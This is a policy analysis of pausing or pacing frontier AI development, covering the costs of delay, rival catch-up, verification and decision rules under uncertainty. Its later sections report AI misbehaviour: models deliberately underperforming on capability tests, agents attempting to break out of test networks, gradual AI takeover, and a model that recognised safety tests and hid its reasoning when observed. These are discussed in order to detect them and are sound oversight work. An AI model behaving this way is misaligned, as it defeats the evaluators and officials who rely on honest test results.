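In both *The A.I. Dilemma* and Bostrom's paper, longer lives could justify much more risk than higher incomes could. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a far stricter limit than either the invented case or Bostrom's. It assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year and discounts the future at 3%, yet its planner accepts an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only below 0.28%. That limit implies that extinction is about 356 times as bad as success would be good. In Bostrom's simplest model, success is 34 times as good as extinction is bad. More data on AI would not reconcile these two limits, because they differ mainly in the value placed on a good outcome.

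The income lost to a pause could still be large. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 30% a year and a pause postponed this by a year, income would be about 21% lower at every later date. After ten years, it would be 11 times today's level instead of 14 times. That loss is small to someone who thinks extra income matters much less as people get richer.

The cost of waiting can be compared with two estimates of what averting the risk is worth. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Jones found in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, even a planner who put the risk at about 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove it. A pause would not remove all of the risk, so it would be worth less than removing it entirely.

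### What existing models would still provide

A pause would leave today's models in use. Semafor's columnist argues that even if frontier development stopped now, current capabilities would support years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. If an agreement moved computing power from training to customer use, as AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would, companies could serve more people.

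This is a strong reply where businesses are still learning to use the models they have. A hospital that hasn't adopted an AI system loses little if a better one comes out six months late. The reply is weaker for discoveries that existing models cannot make, which are the ones Bostrom's calculation includes. Officials can track sales and adoption during a pause, but they can only guess at the discoveries it delays. The loss should be smaller with a waiting period, because companies could sell each new model immediately.

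### A rival catches up

AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

If the United States halted, its lead would probably last longer than these figures suggest, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American ones. They train on the output of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and may steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies did none of this.

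In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a leader stays ahead after it halts. Gan assumes that each month the follower gains a fixed amount from its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap by copying. Copying therefore adds less as the gap shrinks. If copying initially contributes *u* times as much as the follower's own research, the lead lasts (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times as long as it would if the follower kept its initial pace. If four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, *u* is 4 and a lead that would last six months at that pace lasts twelve. If half comes from copying, the same lead lasts a little over eight months.

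Nobody has measured the share that comes from copying. Gan inferred it from AI Futures Project's judgement that China would need about a year to catch up, so the model explains the one-year estimate but doesn't confirm it.

A rival can raise the danger even if it never takes the lead. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80% if both race and 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than top experts then ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by using the AI for defence. If both countries pause for two years, the chance is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes.

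Gan finds that a monthly limit on risk, or a rule that only older models may assist AI research, makes the leader safer but the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader late, when a follower that catches up would have very capable models. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. Amodei's waiting period has the same weakness to some degree. A Chinese company could also learn from a new American model on sale while the developer was still waiting to use it in research.

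ChinaTalk thinks holding back releases would roughly preserve the American lead and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. It expects limits on computing power to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power and China is short of chips. In Gan's scenario, the leader stays ahead if it keeps at least 0.86% of its computing power on capabilities research, well below the 5% that AI Futures Project would allow. Better security would reduce copying by theft, and AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if China came close.

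### What Beijing says

The Chinese government has rejected the American companies' call for a slowdown without denying the danger. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China gives equal weight to development and security. He called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it. China had published a new version of its AI safety framework the day before.

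Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national AI advisory committee, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, and he also wanted incident reporting to be compulsory. Neither man speaks for the government. Still, Gao's exception covers part of what worries Amodei about recursive self-improvement, so a narrow agreement on such systems might be easier to reach than a general limit on the pace of development.

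### Work moves out of sight

A country that signs an agreement has a reason to break it secretly, because by cheating it would advance while its rival stood still. It could use chips that inspectors don't know about, which AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". Bostrom says that an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where outsiders see less and developers may pay more attention to destructive uses. Work could also move to countries that never signed.

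Gan estimates how much inspection would deter a cheat. In an invented example, a country gains 2.5 units by complying, 3.2 by cheating successfully, and 1.0 if its rival discovers the cheating in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. At that rate, 68% of attempts would still succeed. Reducing that share to 10% would take inspections more than three times as intensive as either country in the example would be willing to pay for.

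Inspection also has to get faster as a pause goes on. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but it would need only 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 if it began after two. On Gan's assumptions, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for just under 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection would extend this to almost 32 months, and making both countries do the same verified safety research would extend it to about 25.

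These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The mechanism still seems sound, and it is a problem for long pauses. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, with declared chips, inspected data centres and open research. AI Futures Project also wants hardware that lets inspectors monitor the traffic between chips, and early action to keep the number of undeclared chips small.

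### A jump when the pause ends

During a pause, companies may keep buying chips and their engineers may keep having ideas, and they can use both as soon as it ends. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, research speed doubles when computing power quadruples, so progress would resume twice as fast after a one-year pause. After a five-year pause, companies would have about a thousand times as much computing power, and progress would be 32 times as fast. This assumes that companies keep buying chips at today's rate during the pause, but they might buy fewer if they aren't allowed to train stronger models.

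There is no direct evidence on how large such a jump would be. In Gan's earlier result the jump lowered the risk, but Bostrom thinks a jump could raise the risk, partly because people would have had no practice with the intermediate models. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary computers can run dangerous models, and nobody can enforce anything.

Besides ending the restriction gradually, governments could limit how many chips companies stockpile. AI Futures Project worries most about long international pauses, which would leave a lot of computing power ready for use if the agreement collapsed. For that case it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which, as the name suggests, neither side could count on keeping its stockpile. A pause of a few months would not need such a drastic measure.

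### Entrenched companies and lasting powers

Rules for frontier AI may protect the companies already at the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that under Amodei's plan, companies rich enough to hire armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. A law that covered only frontier companies would spare most small firms, but any that reached the frontier would face the full cost of compliance. A full pause could help weaker companies if the agreement let them catch up while the leaders were paused.

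Fewer competitors might mean less danger from racing. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates, and that adding companies makes them all race harder. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the safer, coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Publishing would reduce racing without concentrating the industry, but it would also give the findings to China. Nobody has measured how much a pause would entrench the leading companies, so a reviewer would have to watch how many remain at the frontier and what they charge.

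Governments could also abuse their new powers. Le Pogam complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control the off switch. AI Futures Project concedes that a government could easily use a limit based on expert estimates of risk against a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor was biased. A limit on computing power applies equally to everyone, and auditors can check it. This is a good reason to start with that cruder limit, even if well-run risk assessments would be safer in principle.

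A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. When it was due to end, resuming would still look dangerous, and officials could postpone the decision repeatedly. Bostrom notes that this can happen even if everyone acts rationally, because decision-makers are seldom very old or very ill and so may always prefer to wait. He expects the danger to be greatest under a strict worldwide agreement, which would leave no country free to continue and might need surveillance powers that outlast it. By contrast, a company that pauses alone has to resume when its rivals catch up. Enforcement that prevents hidden work therefore also makes a pause harder to end, and an agreement strong enough to include China would need firmer limits on its duration than an American law would.

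## How to decide when the probabilities are disputed

The amount of risk a pause would remove and the number of deaths it would cause are both uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and a legislature may have to vote before researchers can narrow either range. Economists and philosophers have developed several rules for such decisions. The rules can lead to different decisions even when everyone accepts the same figures, as an invented case shows.

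A government is considering a one-year pause. The pause has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of human extinction by two percentage points, because researchers use the time well, and a 40% chance of raising it by two points, because a less careful rival takes the lead. The pause also delays medical advances. That delay would cause about 60 million deaths if Bostrom's upper limit is right, but perhaps 5 million if AI would be slow to improve medicine. With 8.2 billion people alive, two points of extinction risk amount to 164 million expected deaths.

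The table shows how many million lives the government saves by pausing, compared with not pausing. A minus sign marks lives lost.

| Cost of the delay | If the pause lowers the risk (60%) | If the pause raises the risk (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million lives | 159 | −169 | 27.8 |
| 60 million lives | 104 | −224 | −27.2 |

### Expected value

Officials who maximise expected value multiply each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the best total. For a pause, this comes down to one comparison. The break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would repay the cost, is

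deaths caused by the delay / people alive.

To be worthwhile, the pause must cut the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points if the delay causes 5 million deaths, and by at least 0.73 points if it causes 60 million. The expected cut is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points, so the pause is worthwhile in the first case but not the second. The break-even point is about 33 million deaths.

By the same comparison, if a pause would either lower or raise the risk by two percentage points, officials should be at least 51.5% sure that it would lower the risk before they support it. That threshold assumes the delay would cause 5 million deaths, and it rises to 68% if the delay would cause 60 million.

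A government that follows this rule over many decisions should save more lives than one that doesn't. That is a good reason to use it for road safety or vaccines, but a weaker one for extinction risk, because no later decision could make up for a bad result. The more common objection is that the probabilities are guesses, so the answer is a guess too.

Officials can sometimes use the break-even figure without agreeing on the probabilities. A pause cannot remove more risk than there is, so someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should reject a pause that would lead to 60 million deaths, however well it works. If it would lead to 5 million deaths, they should accept it provided that it removes at least about a sixth of the risk. But when plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do for many people, officials can't use the calculation to decide.

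The result also depends on whose lives count. If officials include 100 billion potential future people, the break-even reduction for the costlier delay falls from 0.73 points to about 0.06. Even a government that counts only its own gains might pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that compare the expected payoff of racing with the cost of a catastrophe. Each has a level of risk above which it would pause even if the other kept racing.

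### Precaution and the worst case

Many laws and treaties contain a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against a danger before scientists have confirmed it. Governments adopted a well-known version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

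Principle 15 concerns the environment, but supporters of a pause can make the same argument about AI to opponents who want proof of the danger before they will act. The argument doesn't show that a pause is right, because officials still have to use the break-even calculation to decide whether a pause is cost-effective.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require a government to act against any serious harm that it cannot rule out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle can forbid every option. In the example, the government could not pause, because pausing might raise the probability of extinction. It could not carry on either, because that might leave the probability two percentage points higher than necessary. Sunstein thinks people usually miss the contradiction because they consider only one of the dangers.

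*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the mistakes a country could make over a treaty to halt frontier AI. If the country is wrong to refuse, the result is extinction. If it is wrong to halt, it loses economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. This comparison clearly favors signing, but it omits the possibility, given a 40% chance in the example, that a halt itself makes extinction more likely.

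In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to define when governments should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adapted conditions from John Rawls:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The threats they consider are realistic.

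Gardiner's first and third conditions fit frontier AI well, and the fourth has fit well since the attack on Hugging Face. The second is doubtful, because people who are old or ill may care a lot about new treatments. A pause by one country also does not guarantee a minimum outcome if a rival can cause the catastrophe. The conditions therefore give much stronger support to a worldwide halt that inspectors can verify than to an American pause.

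Critics doubt that one precautionary principle can cover every case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. This gives drafters a reason to check what each clause protects against rather than rely on the word "precautionary".

Another cautious rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between the result and what the best choice would have achieved. In the example, even at the lower cost, the regret is 169 million lives if the government pauses and the pause backfires, and 159 million if it carries on and a pause would have helped. Officials following this rule would therefore not pause. But the rule ignores probabilities, so they would still not pause if a pause were 99% likely to help. That is too extreme when officials have any evidence about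 which outcome is more likely.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Officials can give bad outcomes extra weight without looking only at the worst one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, and risk-avoidance is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when people know the probabilities. The paper concludes that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution.

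The choice between the two can reverse the verdict here. Ambiguity-averse officials don't trust the 60%, so they might treat the 40% chance of a backfire as 50%. The expected cut in risk is then zero, so they should reject the pause at either cost.

Risk-averse officials could instead accept the 60% but square the probability of survival, which gives extinction more weight. Suppose the risk of extinction without a pause is 10%, so the 90% chance of survival counts as 81%. The pause lowers the average risk to 9.6%, and the 90.4% chance of survival counts as 81.7%. The improvement is now worth 0.72 points instead of 0.4. The loss of 60 million lives counts as 0.60 points, since those people would die anyway if humanity did not survive. The improvement is larger than the loss, so the pause now passes even at the higher death toll. Squaring is only one possible weighting, but the example shows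 that fear of extinction and distrust of the estimates are different reasons for caution.

Surprises may also justify precaution. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), a regulator chooses between an option it understands well and one whose results depend on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, a list of known risks makes the second option look too good. The regulator can correct for this by adding one entry for everything it failed to list. It should then choose the first option if that option's advantage in the extra entry, multiplied by the entry's weight, exceeds the second option's known advantage.

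At the higher cost in the example, not pausing comes out ahead by 27.2 million lives. If officials give the extra entry a weight of 5%, pausing would have to save 544 million lives in that entry to change the result, equivalent to cutting extinction risk by about 6.6 percentage points. That is a large effect, but perhaps not an absurd one for AI systems that nobody has built. Although today's models are more familiar than next year's, a pause can bring surprises too, because no government has ever tried to stop an industry like this one.

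Gan uses a milder worst-case rule, in which a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator can't rule out. In Gan's scenario, a company can stay within a monthly limit on risk and a one-year limit on delay by first putting all its computing power into safety, then following the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research.

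If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the plan reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of pure safety work, and the loss is 4.1%. Regulators can therefore reduce customers' losses by measuring how productive safety research is. But they cannot make any such guarantee if they have to allow for the possibility that the research achieves nothing.

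### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

The economist Martin Weitzman questioned in 2009 whether expected-value calculations work at all for catastrophes. His subject was climate change, but the argument is general. A risk has a fat tail if disasters become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose that a disaster killing a million people has a 1% chance of happening, and that every tenfold rise in the death toll makes the disaster five times less likely. The expected deaths are:

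| Death toll | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.008% | 80,000 |

Each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends mostly on the disasters that experts know least about. If the rows continued forever, the total would be infinite. Weitzman showed that something similar can happen when people don't know how much of their consumption a disaster would destroy, and each further loss hurts more than the last. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis of the race to build human-level AI, cites Weitzman's work as support for aggressive precaution under deep uncertainty.

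William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered that Weitzman's result needs special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm from losing consumption has to grow without limit as people approach having nothing. If that harm has a limit, the infinity disappears and governments can compare costs and benefits in the usual way. People's behaviour suggests that it does have a limit, since they accept small risks of death every day for modest gains.

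Nordhaus's answer works for AI if officials count only people alive today, because a catastrophe can kill at most 8.2 billion people. The expected loss is then large but finite, so the break-even calculation is valid. Weitzman's argument still gives officials a reason to plan for unlikely outcomes as well as the most likely one, since the unlikely ones may account for most of the expected deaths.

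Concern about extinction does not justify every policy, as critics sometimes say it would, if we count only people now alive. A minute chance of extinction does not then outweigh every ordinary harm. A pause that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,200 expected lives, far too few to justify a delay that caused 5 million deaths.

The charge is much stronger against people who count future generations. With ten quadrillion future people at stake, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is worth ten billion lives, which outweighs the harm from any delay. But a pause could equally raise the risk by one in a million, and nobody could tell which. At these stakes, the harm from delay hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether a pause makes extinction more or less likely overall. Officials can avoid being led by arbitrary tiny numbers if they ignore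 any claimed reduction that lacks a mechanism and some evidence. The main dispute about AI is over much larger probabilities, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260.

### Keeping the option to change course

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published another argument for caution in 1974, using the example of a wilderness that could be developed. The owner can wait and develop the land next year, but can't restore it once it has been developed. When the owner expects to learn more about the land's value, waiting has an extra benefit, called option value, which a calculation based on today's averages leaves out.

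A government can likewise end a pause, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of human control. Opponents of a pause can reply that deaths caused by delay are irreversible too, and that the United States might never regain a lost lead. They can also use Arrow and Fisher's argument, since a government that doesn't pause this year can still pause next year.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the option to pause later is disappearing. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to look for groups of chips 81 times smaller after four years. A single discovery can cut the requirement even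 faster. The transformer design behind today's language models saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself. Governments may also build secret data centres in the meantime.

Option value can decide whether the pause in the example passes. Suppose the government reviews the pause after three months, correctly finds out whether it is helping, and ends it at once if it is not. Suppose also that the effects on risk and the cost of delay build up evenly over the year. A pause that works still cuts the risk by two points, but one that backfires now adds only half a point. The expected cut rises from 0.4 points to 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. The expected cost at 60 million lives a year falls from 0.73 points to 0.51, because the pause may end early. The pause now passes at both costs.

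At the higher cost, the review has to reach the right answer only about 65% of the time. That may be possible for some important questions, such as whether a rival is catching up or whether safeguards developed on one model work on another. It is less likely for dangers that appear only in models nobody has trained. The government also has to be willing to end the pause, which can easily continue by default because resuming always looks dangerous. Drafters may gain more from an early review with the power to end the pause than from a better estimate of the cost of delay.

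Pacing can also have option value if officials adjust the limit as they learn. Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that such a speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

### Preparing before deciding

Governments can also look for measures that they would not regret even if the danger proved small. The Institute for Progress gives five criteria. A measure should:

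1. target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous;
4. not put the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

Incident reporting and better cyber defences are good examples. The $84 million a year that the institute recommends for CAISI is also small by the standards of safety policy. American regulators commonly accept costs of around $13 million to prevent one death, so the agency would justify its budget by preventing six or seven deaths a year. It could do that by finding ordinary flaws in medical or transport software, even if it had no effect on the risk of extinction.

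Preparation can also make a later pause more likely to succeed. In the example, if auditors and inspection technology raised the chance that the pause helps from 60% to 70%, the expected cut in risk would double to 0.8 points and the pause would pass at either cost. Fist and colleagues report that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technology to verify how AI chips are used. They warn that without this technology, governments could not check a more precise limit, so "pacing" could turn out to mean pausing.

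Preparation does little good if the danger arrives first. It can also become an excuse, since a government can always set up another programme instead of making a difficult decision. But these measures don't prevent a government from pausing at the same time, and a government that pauses will need most of them. A low-regret rule is therefore a good guide to what officials should do this year, though not to whether they should pause.

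### Halting first

Two of the groups that want a halt rely mainly on a risk ceiling, a level nobody should accept whatever the benefits. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry and others for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, they would err on the side of caution and forbid any above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek's R1 model used.

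They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but would rather prepare for a long halt and let leaders end it early. The length makes a large difference to the expected value. If each year of the halt loses 60 million lives, the loss over 30 years is equivalent to 22 percentage points of risk, more than twice the 10% risk. If each year loses 5 million, it is equivalent to 1.8 points.

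A 10% risk is therefore not enough to justify decades of delay for someone who counts only living people and accepts the highest estimate of the harm from delay. Scher and colleagues can answer that 10% is a moderate estimate, and that they don't expect developers to solve alignment in time without a halt. They could also count future generations. But a legislator can accept their 10% estimate without accepting their timetable.

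Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China seems determined to race, he would have the country resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. His ceiling therefore applies only while an agreement is possible. After that, every option exceeds the ceiling, so he would choose the least bad one.

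In the example, the signal to China could matter more than the research. Suppose the pause has a 10% chance of leading to a five-year international halt that removes 10 points of risk. If each year of delay loses 60 million lives, that loss offsets 3.7 of those points over five years, leaving a net gain of 6.3. A 10% chance of that gain adds 0.63 points, bringing the total benefit of the pause to about 1.03, which is enough to justify it. Lifland's proposal therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders would see an American halt as a sign of good faith or as a chance to catch up.

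### Pacing and building the option

Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends mostly on how people build it and how governments control it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In the example, he would try to raise the 60% by deciding what researchers do with the time and by keeping the American lead.

This is sensible advice under any of the rules, but it assumes that careful work can make the risk small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who doubts this for superintelligence, argues in his response that Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to improve it makes sense only on that assumption. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

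Amodei, like MIRI, treats one outcome as unacceptable, but his is that authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This explains why he can agree with MIRI that the danger is serious and still call a pause undesirable. If he instead weighed a Chinese lead against other harms, he would have to say how much extinction risk he would accept to prevent it.

The Institute for Progress combines option value with low-regret preparation. It is unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so it wants the government to build the ability to pace but use it only if AI research crosses a dangerous threshold. It hopes that people who disagree about whether AI will reach such a threshold can still agree on what to do if it does. It fears that an unprepared government would react to a crisis with crude measures, such as a general ban on new data centres.

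This plan commits nobody to act, because crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources away from risky research. Some of the 23 recommendations are also not low-regret for everyone. The institute wants tighter controls on the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would preserve the American lead but might make it harder to reach the agreement the institute also wants.

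### Resilience, and opposition to any slowdown

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In their essay for AI Snake Oil, they recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from accidents and attacks. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI proved to be a normal technology. As one example of the approach they recommend, they cite the new limits on automated trading that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010.

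Narayanan and Kapoor's rule resembles low-regret preparation, since stronger hospitals and better cyber defences are useful whether or not AI is unusually dangerous. Its weakness is that regulators can learn from a crash only if people survive it. They also say they describe the median outcome and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. A median forecast leaves out the unlikely catastrophes that other camps worry about, so it can be correct and still be a poor basis for this decision.

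Their forecast is also hard to use against a pause. If AI spreads as slowly as they expect, a year's delay at the frontier should cause far fewer than 60 million deaths, and in the example a low death toll from delay favours pausing. Their better argument concerns inequality and the risk that a pause could leave power with a few companies or officials. Both harms are real possibilities, but they are hard to compare with a number of deaths.

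Opponents of any slowdown mostly dispute the inputs. If Trump is right that the feared events won't happen, a pause would remove no risk, and even 5 million lives would be too many to lose to it. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims but not evidence that they are false.

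In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the security expert John Strand makes the more practical objection that calls for a slowdown have little effect while both governments have enormous incentives to continue. A pause that nobody keeps removes no risk, and one that companies obeyed in only one country might mainly help the other. In the example, opponents can reject the pause without believing that AI is safe. If the loss from delay is the lower figure, they need only put the chance that the pause helps at 51% instead of 60%. More argument about whether AI is dangerous would persuade few people who reject a pause for this reason, but better evidence about how quickly China would catch up, and whether it would join, might persuade more.

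## What would count as success, as failure and as the end of the pause

"No catastrophe" is a poor measure of success, because a quiet year is almost as likely under a useless agreement as under a good one. Catastrophe is also a poor definition of failure, because by the time it is met, it may be too late to act. AI Futures Project thinks an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. If a law counted only a billion deaths as failure, governments might lose the ability to intervene long before that point. An earlier marker would be that a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centre. Markers like this leave time to act, but they are somewhat vague, and countries may find it harder to agree on them.

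Drafters can replace the missing outcome with four levels of results that people can observe while the agreement is in force.

| Level | Question | Possible measure | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did frontier capabilities slow down? | Scores on private tests, against a trend written down beforehand | Make models underperform on the tests |
| Outputs | Did people do the promised work? | Published results, by an agreed date | Promise work that is nearly finished |
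| Safety results | Do safeguards hold under independent attack, and do serious incidents fall for a given level of capability? | Attackers' success rate; incidents per million hours of use | Choose weak attackers; report fewer incidents |
| Readiness to resume | Could developers build the next model safely? | A case for safety that outside assessors accept | Choose friendly assessors; lower the standard |

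A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. A company can obey a limit on the pace of AI development and waste the extra time, or finish all the promised research without making its next model any safer.

### Whether capabilities slowed

To measure a slowdown, assessors need to know how fast capabilities would have grown without it. Fist and colleagues say AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If those trends continued for six months, software ability would grow 1.8-fold and cyber ability 2.3-fold. Under a full pause, both should stay roughly level. If pacing halved the speed of progress, cyber ability should still grow about 1.5-fold.

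A pause is therefore easier to check than pacing, and a small delay is very hard to detect. If cyber ability is forecast to double every five months, a waiting period that delays progress by two months would leave it about 24% below the forecast. But the same shortfall would appear after a year without any delay if the true doubling time were six months.

Companies could also comply with an agreement that hardly slows AI progress. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Drafters can guard against this by stating the intended slowdown as a number, alongside the rules meant to produce it.

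AI Futures Project suggests two ways to catch a company that trains its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could give a model some extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out an ability it was hiding. They could also have AI auditors read all of the company's research for signs that someone had trained a model to underperform. Interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies divide their computing power if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though the group would prefer auditors inside the company.

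Companies can game the starting point too. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already stated in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had recently delayed training a new base model for more than a month. The company listed slower progress from safety measures as a possible risk to investors, but five weeks later Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible behaviour. The blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders cannot check the dates. Companies should therefore give auditors their training schedules before the agreement starts, because otherwise a company could invent an ambitious plan and take credit for delaying it. Auditors could check whether a schedule is realistic by comparing it with the gaps between the company's earlier models.

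### Whether people did the promised work

Assessors can check outputs more easily than any other level if the agreement describes them precisely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants time for better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. These are sensible fields, but none has an end point, so a company could claim progress in all four whatever happened.

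A deliverable needs an owner, a deadline and a result that could be unfavorable. "Improve containment" has none of these. A better deliverable would require an outside team, by the third month, to repeat the July test on a disconnected network and publish whether the agents still try to break out. The team can finish this task even if the result embarrasses the company.

The easiest way to game a list of deliverables is to fill it with work that is almost done. For instance, a list that included the 18,000 security issues Anthropic had already fixed would have been partly complete on the first day. Drafters could ask each company to mark which tasks require a pause in training. If a company marks none, its work may be useful, but it isn't a reason for a pause.

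### Whether the safeguards hold

Safety results matter more than compliance or outputs because safety is the agreement's purpose. One way to get them is to pay outside attackers to defeat a company's safeguards, first on the day the pause begins and again before it ends. They might try to steal a model's weights, make the model help with a weapon, or get an agent out of its test network. If they have the same time and money both times and succeed half as often the second time, the safeguards have improved against that kind of attack. They should also try separately with the newest tools, since real attackers will have those.

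A company could choose weak attackers, give them too little time, or repeat the test until its safeguard passed. If a bad safeguard has a 10% chance of passing one test by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. Assessors should therefore choose the attackers and publish every attempt.

Counting real incidents provides another measure, but the total can mislead. In this invented example, safeguards halve the rate of serious incidents for both older and newer models:

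| Models in use | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 8 incidents in 8 million hours (1.0 per million) | 1 in 2 million hours (0.5 per million) |
| Newest | 8 in 2 million hours (4.0 per million) | 16 in 8 million hours (2.0 per million) |
| Total | 16 in 10 million hours | 17 in 10 million hours |

The total number of incidents goes up because people have moved most of their work to the newest models, which are more dangerous. Reviewers should therefore compare incidents at a given level of capability. The same shift could occur during a full pause as customers replaced old models with the best existing ones.

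Underreporting would bias every number in the table. Auditors could estimate it by staging harmless incidents without warning the staff who are supposed to report them. If staff report 12 of 20 staged incidents, they are catching about 60%, so nine reports of genuine incidents suggest that about 15 occurred. This works only if staff cannot tell which incidents are staged, and tests of the models have the same limitation.

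### When a model recognises the test

Rodriguez reports that in 2026 OpenAI's Astra identified about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down less of its reasoning when it detected that someone was reading it. This weakens the two methods evaluators rely on most, which are observing a model's behaviour and reading its reasoning.

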